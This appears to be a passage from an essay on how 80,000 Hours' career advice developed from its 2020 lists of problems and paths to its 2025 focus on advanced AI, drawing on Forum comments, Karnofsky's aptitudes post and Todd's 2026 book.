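Readers mostly welcomed Koehler's two lists but argued about individual entries, at greatest length about formal verification. A commenter called Rohin could see no way for it to make AI much safer. Rohin argued that ordinary mathematics is the right tool for showing that a system's design is safe, because it works at a more abstract level and takes far less effort. Formal verification then checks that the program matches the design. This catches bugs, but Rohin struggled to think of one that would turn an otherwise safe AI system against people without anyone noticing in time. Someone who had done research in the field later replied that mathematicians' proofs contain errors fairly often, so with such high stakes it could be worth checking the design formally too. Formal verification had a better case in cybersecurity, but Rohin thought that anyone interested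 in that should simply become a cybersecurity expert.

Another commenter thought 80,000 Hours had underrated research management by describing it as support for other people's work. A head of research can decide what a whole organisation studies. Koehler agreed that this version of the job might do more good and said she would clarify the entry.

A commenter called Pablo wanted to add protecting effective altruism to the list of problems. Pablo put the chance that the movement would disappear or lose most of its value within a decade at perhaps 15%. Koehler guessed that most people would give a lower figure, and said the subject belonged under building effective altruism, which 80,000 Hours already treated as a priority.

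The reader who suggested specialising in Indonesia did so partly because every major foreign ministry already has many experts on Russia. Someone who started now might be one of very few Indonesia specialists when demand for them grew, and would probably be in their forties or fifties by then, when people in such careers tend to have the most influence. The reader had spent less than ten minutes looking into Indonesia, and conceded that there would be few jobs if few people thought the country important.

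The other comment was about becoming a historian. The commenter recommended a PhD in economics instead, since economic historians study many of the same questions and have more career options if academia does not work out. Koehler revised the entry accordingly. Both comments suggest that people who leave a crowded field risk moving into another that may be crowded too. 80,000 Hours itself warned that academic history has few positions and often leaves people with little to fall back on.

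## How did the advice change after 2020?

Replying to Wiblin on 3 July 2020, LuisMota preferred a method for exploring unfamiliar careers to longer lists of them. 80,000 Hours published such a method on 3 December 2020. *A new, cause-general career planning process* (Todd, 2020) introduced a long article and worksheet for people willing to spend days on a career plan, whichever problems they cared about. Readers start with their ultimate goals, choose a global problem, list longer-term careers they might pursue and settle on a strategy. They then pick a next job and some back-up options, look into whatever they are most unsure about, and act.

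Todd told a commenter that the structure resembled the charity's older planning tool but that the guidance was far more detailed. It included new advice on investigating a problem for oneself. It also made clearer that "getting good at something useful or influential" could be a sound long-term plan, even if the work did not tackle a problem directly. Todd said this addressed one of the main past criticisms of the charity's advice, which he had raised himself that September.

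Todd also wanted to correct the impression that everyone should work on AI safety as quickly as possible. Some readers felt guilty because they lacked the mathematical skills for it. He suggested judging how "EA" a career was by whether the person had thought carefully about a plan and put it into practice, rather than by whether they were in a priority path. This standard is very different from the charity's 2015 scoring system and much harder to measure.

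The new process met most of LuisMota's request, but there is no sign that the request prompted it. Todd mentioned neither the comment nor the June posts. He wrote that the charity had always meant to balance its 2019 summary of key ideas, which emphasised specific problems and paths, with more general advice. In December a commenter repeated LuisMota's request for real examples, and Todd replied that adding them was perhaps the top priority for further work.

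By May 2021 the charity had turned the article into a free weekly course with a three-page summary. 80000_Hours (2021), in *A (free) weekly career planning course for positive impact*, said the eight-part course drew on academic research on decision making and its experience advising more than 1,000 people.

### Four ways to find a path

The third part of the course deals most directly with Wiblin's complaint. In 80,000 Hours' *How to generate ideas for longer-term paths*, the charity urges readers to "aim broad", because people tend to think too narrowly and to stick with the status quo and with whatever is socially desirable. It offers four ways to come up with options:

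- Start with a pressing problem and work out what it most needs. Someone who thinks AI safety most needs good research could do the research, help a research organisation run better, or promote a culture of safety inside an AI company.
- Build transferable career capital. A journalist, data scientist or senior civil servant can later apply their skills to whichever problems turn out to be most pressing.
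- List your strengths and ask how they might help. The charity thinks this a slightly overrated place to start, since some needs are far more pressing than others, but more useful for people who already have a lot of experience.
- Consider what a community needs. The reader imagines the ideal division of effort within it, looks for the biggest gaps, and asks which of them they could fill, given their abilities compared with other members'.

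The last of these turns Todd's portfolio idea into an exercise for one person. 80,000 Hours recommends using all four, or the first two if time is short, and then shortlisting three to six paths. It also prompts readers to consider what they would do if they couldn't have any of their top options, which was LuisMota's problem.

*Career Workbook*, a version for small groups, leaves out the community exercise. It has participants list at least ten paths before they start narrowing down, but allows only five minutes for the first five or more. That might be enough time to get people past their first idea, but it isn't enough to learn whether an unfamiliar field has any employers. For that, the charity's article mostly tells readers to talk to people who work in the field. The article also includes the charity's own lists of promising roles, so it still steers readers somewhat towards familiar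 paths.

### Choosing by aptitude

In June 2021, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed a different approach in *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (Karnofsky, 2021). He suggested that people choose an aptitude, meaning a type of work they could become very good at, before settling on a cause or role. He listed nine aptitudes, including running organisations, politics and bureaucracy, research, communication, software engineering and information security.

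Karnofsky reasoned that it is partly luck whether a suitable job exists in a given cause at a given time. Somebody who fails to get one learns little about what they are good at or what to do next, whereas they can develop and test most aptitudes in many places. A person who wants to run organisations can join almost any small, growing company and see whether they win promotions and whether impressive colleagues would recommend them warmly. Karnofsky thought someone trying out communication could get a good idea of their progress in two or three years. He guessed that a year of full-time independent work would be enough for somebody who was an excellent fit for research on longtermist questions.

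Karnofsky thought that how good a person was at an aptitude usually mattered more than which one they chose. One of his rules of thumb was to pick the aptitude where the fewest people would be more sought after than you. He put more weight on personal fit than Koehler had in 2020.

Karnofsky admitted that his approach "won't make it easier for people to get the jobs they want", because few jobs focused directly on longtermist goals. But in the meantime, even people who never got such a job could donate, host events, introduce friends to longtermism and stay ready to change jobs for a good opportunity. He guessed that a person who excelled at other work and was truly prepared to switch would often do more good in expectation than someone performing less well in a top-priority career.

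A commenter, Linch, doubted that steady progress over many years was the best preparation. Linch said that early cryptocurrency traders and amateurs who forecast the pandemic well had succeeded through short, intense periods of work. Linch also thought that fairly junior people did much of the most important work in AI safety. Karnofsky agreed that newcomers can do well quickly in a neglected field. But he expected the most critical period for AI to create opportunities for people who were already senior in governments and AI laboratories, or who had spent years building an audience. He thought generalists would not have those opportunities.

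Another reader, who had read the post about six months earlier, thought it had probably done more harm than good to their plans. It had led them to think they could carry on much as before while paying a little more attention to certain skills. They wished they had instead asked what the future needed and then learned to do that. They also recommended being suspicious of any career advice that leaves you doing roughly what you had already planned. This warning applies to Wiblin's advice too, since a long enough list of promising jobs will include something close to what a person already does. Even so, this reader admitted they were still not investing enough in career capital.

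A year after Wiblin's post, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff agreed with most of what Karnofsky had written about which talents were useful. The staff member thought one weakness of the charity's advice was that its five broad categories of career were too general, and that the priority paths still often overshadowed them.

In February 2024, 80,000 Hours published a series on eight sets of skills. *Our new series on building skills* (2024) explains that the charity did this because many readers had come away from the site underrating career capital and trying to have an impact immediately. Wiblin had raised a similar worry in 2020. The charity now argued that a few jobs do far more good than the rest, that career capital is one of the main ways to get them, and that most young people should prioritise building it. Discussions with Karnofsky and his post on aptitudes had partly inspired the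 focus on skills.

None of these three announcements, by Todd, Karnofsky and the charity, mentions the June 2020 posts. Thirteen later Forum posts and comments link to Wiblin's post, most of them updates, reading lists or comments. More than 50 link to Karnofsky's, including the charity's announcement of the skills series. *Intro to career choice* (Lizka 2022), a reading list for the Forum, includes both Wiblin's post and Karnofsky's.

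Karnofsky is the only documented source for the later focus on skills. The June posts may well have affected the later advice too, since Wiblin, Koehler and Todd were colleagues and could have influenced each other without linking to each other's work.

### What became of the two lists

By June 2026, 80,000 Hours was sorting its articles and podcasts under topic headings, with a count of the items under each. A heading is only a rough sign of continued interest, because some items are older than the 2020 lists and a topic can have a heading without being a recommendation. Still, the career paths have lasted much better than the problems. These entries from Wiblin's lists have a heading that closely matches them:

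| 2020 entry | Type | Heading in 2026 | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great power conflict | Problem | Great power conflict | 30 |
| Stable totalitarianism | Problem | Totalitarianism | 21 |
| Resilience of civilisation | Problem | Civilisational resilience | 17 |
| S-risks | Problem | S-risks | 10 |
| Space governance | Problem | Space governance | 8 |
| Journalism | Path | Journalism | 27 |
| Information security | Path | Information security | 20 |
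| Public intellectual | Path | Being a public intellectual | 17 |
| AI hardware | Path | AI hardware expertise | 14 |
| Research manager or personal assistant | Path | Research management; High impact executive assistance | 14; 9 |
| Historian | Path | History of large societal trends | 11 |
| Long-term philanthropic fund | Path | Longtermist philanthropy | 9 |
| Specialist on Russia or India | Path | Specialist in emerging global powers | 8 |

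Four more paths fit under the wider headings of policy, non-profit entrepreneurship, non-technical work at AI laboratories, and meeting a need in the effective altruism community. Only formal verification has no close equivalent, and the charity had begun to play it down within two months.

Twelve of the 17 problems have no heading of their own in 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive*, among them voting reform, global governance, whole brain emulation and safeguarding liberal democracy. Of the twelve, atomically precise manufacturing, global public goods, improving values and individual reasoning had headings in an older version. Between the two versions, the number of items under great power conflict rose from 17 to 30, and under civilisational resilience from 6 to 17. The welfare of wild animals, which Wiblin had put among the ideas he was sceptical about, now has a heading with 14 items.

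The charity kept the articles even when it dropped a heading. In 2026 it listed 141 items under "Other pressing problems", including six problem profiles from September 2022. It published its first full review of journalism that same month and revised it in 2023.

In December 2022, 80,000 Hours published a review of information security, a path from the 2020 list that it had not yet studied closely in June 2020. It now calls the review "AI security", and updated it in June 2026. Readers therefore got the detailed write-up they had lacked, but with a narrower purpose. The charity's advice on China has also become more focused on AI. It now has a heading for AI safety and governance work related to China, alongside its older one for coordination between China and the West.

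The charity said in 2020 that it expected to write up some of these paths properly, so the reviews are partly a follow-through on the June project. They are not evidence that Wiblin's appeal caused anyone to change jobs.

### The turn to advanced AI

In March 2025 the charity decided to focus its proactive effort on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI that can do a very wide range of the things people can do. The Forum version of the announcement, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80000_Hours and Bowerman, 2025), says AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. The version on the charity's own site, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025), says "within the next decade" instead. In both, the charity justifies the change by the size of the risks and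 how little work has been done to reduce them. It promised to keep its existing content online.

In *80000 hours pivots to ai and how ea should handle community*, a young newcomer to the movement reported that roughly 80% of the charity's new podcasts and other content would be about AGI, and that the charity might not promote its older material on other causes. The newcomer thought the change might be justified but was wary of how little openness and consultation there had been. In April 2020, Todd had planned to spend about half of the charity's effort outside the priority paths. The two figures measure different things, so the exact narrowing is unclear, but readers will probably judge the charity's priorities by its new content, even if the older material stays online.

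Another critic feared that people who concentrate on one means of doing good can lose sight of the good itself, and saw the charity's new focus as the clearest example. Koehler, who had compiled most of the 2020 lists, agreed that there were some concerning signs, but said she had also met people in AI safety who questioned the prevailing views about what to do. She wanted more research comparing causes. She thought it would be hard to stay open to changing one's mind while pursuing the chosen means with enough focus to be effective.

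On 26 June 2025, 80,000 Hours revised its list of problems, broadening its coverage of those that could follow from AGI (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). It added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and began adding articles on other challenges that advanced AI could create or worsen. For simplicity, it removed "meta" problems, which are worth solving mainly because doing so would help with others.

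Some of the 2020 ideas have come back as concerns about AI. The danger that somebody could use AI to seize power is similar to the risk of stable totalitarianism, and Todd now counts space governance among the emerging challenges of advanced AI.

The top of the ranking had hardly changed. Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) reprinted a statement in January in which the charity dates its prioritization of AI and catastrophic pandemics to 2016, four years before Wiblin's post. The narrowing in 2025 was mainly in where the charity put its own effort.

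80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI, and only tens on many other risks. If those figures are right, a newcomer might join fewer people by working on one of the neglected risks, which is much the same argument Koehler made in 2020 for spreading out. But a risk that few people work on can also have few employers.

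### More kinds of job, fewer problems

Todd, who was by then focusing on AI in his own career, published a book in 2026, also called *80,000 Hours*. The publisher's page promotes it to general readers who want satisfying work that helps others and will survive an age of AI. In May, Todd said on 80,000 Hours' podcast that most of the book consists of methods anybody can use, whichever causes they favour, and that his own recommendations take up a relatively small part. In those recommendations he puts AI first, particularly the risks that people lose control of it and that a few people use it to gain extreme power.

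In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd explains that he and the charity began with global health before moving towards pandemics and AI. This change in their top problem gives some support to his 2020 suggestion that a "cause X" might overtake the priorities of the day, and to the case for building transferable skills.

On the podcast, Todd complained that people equate AI with the alignment problem and assume only technical researchers can help. He compared what was coming to the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Preventing extreme concentrations of power requires people who understand society and geopolitics, and pandemic preparedness mainly requires engineers and people who can build companies. When the charity surveyed organisations about their biggest shortages, many named operations, which covers management, finance, hiring and similar work. Todd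 also wanted more communicators, policy specialists, lawyers, economists and historians.

Todd used Jess Whittlestone's career to show that people can come to enjoy a field they did not start out caring about. She studied philosophy at Oxford and wanted to continue, but could not see how it would have much impact. She tried several other paths, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, moved into AI ethics and policy, and eventually led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her career also included the kind of work outside the usual employers that Wiblin had recommended.

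80,000 Hours now focuses on fewer problems but recommends a wider range of jobs within AI. That range began to widen before 2025, since Wiblin's list already included AI hardware and non-technical work at AI laboratories. 80,000 Hours is probably less helpful in 2026 than it was in 2020 to someone who wants to reform voting systems, and more helpful to an accountant willing to work for an AI safety organisation.

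A wider range of roles reduces crowding only if there are enough jobs. Todd told 80,000 Hours listeners that many jobs were very competitive, although people had moved into the field within months. He recommended taking a short course, talking to people already in the field, applying widely (including to fellowships lasting three months to two years) and completing a project to show employers. His advice for anyone who received no offers was close to Wiblin's original recommendation. They could spend a year or two learning a useful skill at a start-up, in government or in a different cause. They could also keep their current job and donate, explain AI to other people, or build political support for a pause in its development.

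The biggest difference from 2020 is how much time Todd thinks people have before AGI arrives. On a visit to the San Francisco area in February 2026, he was shocked to hear forecasters he respected give a 10% chance that AI would automate AI research that year. He told the podcast that building career capital and exploring many options are worth more the longer people have. If AGI comes within three years, a student who spends those years exploring may be too late to help. But someone who spends ten years rising through government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so it can be worth betting that there is time.

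As a compromise, Todd suggests planning for AGI to arrive somewhat later than the earliest plausible date. He thinks young people should generally give more weight to slower scenarios, while established people can concentrate on fast ones. In 2024, 80,000 Hours thought the decision to do a machine learning PhD should not depend much on when AGI would arrive. Todd now thinks the value of career capital depends more on timing, which weakens Wiblin's case for exploring, especially for experienced people who expect AGI soon.
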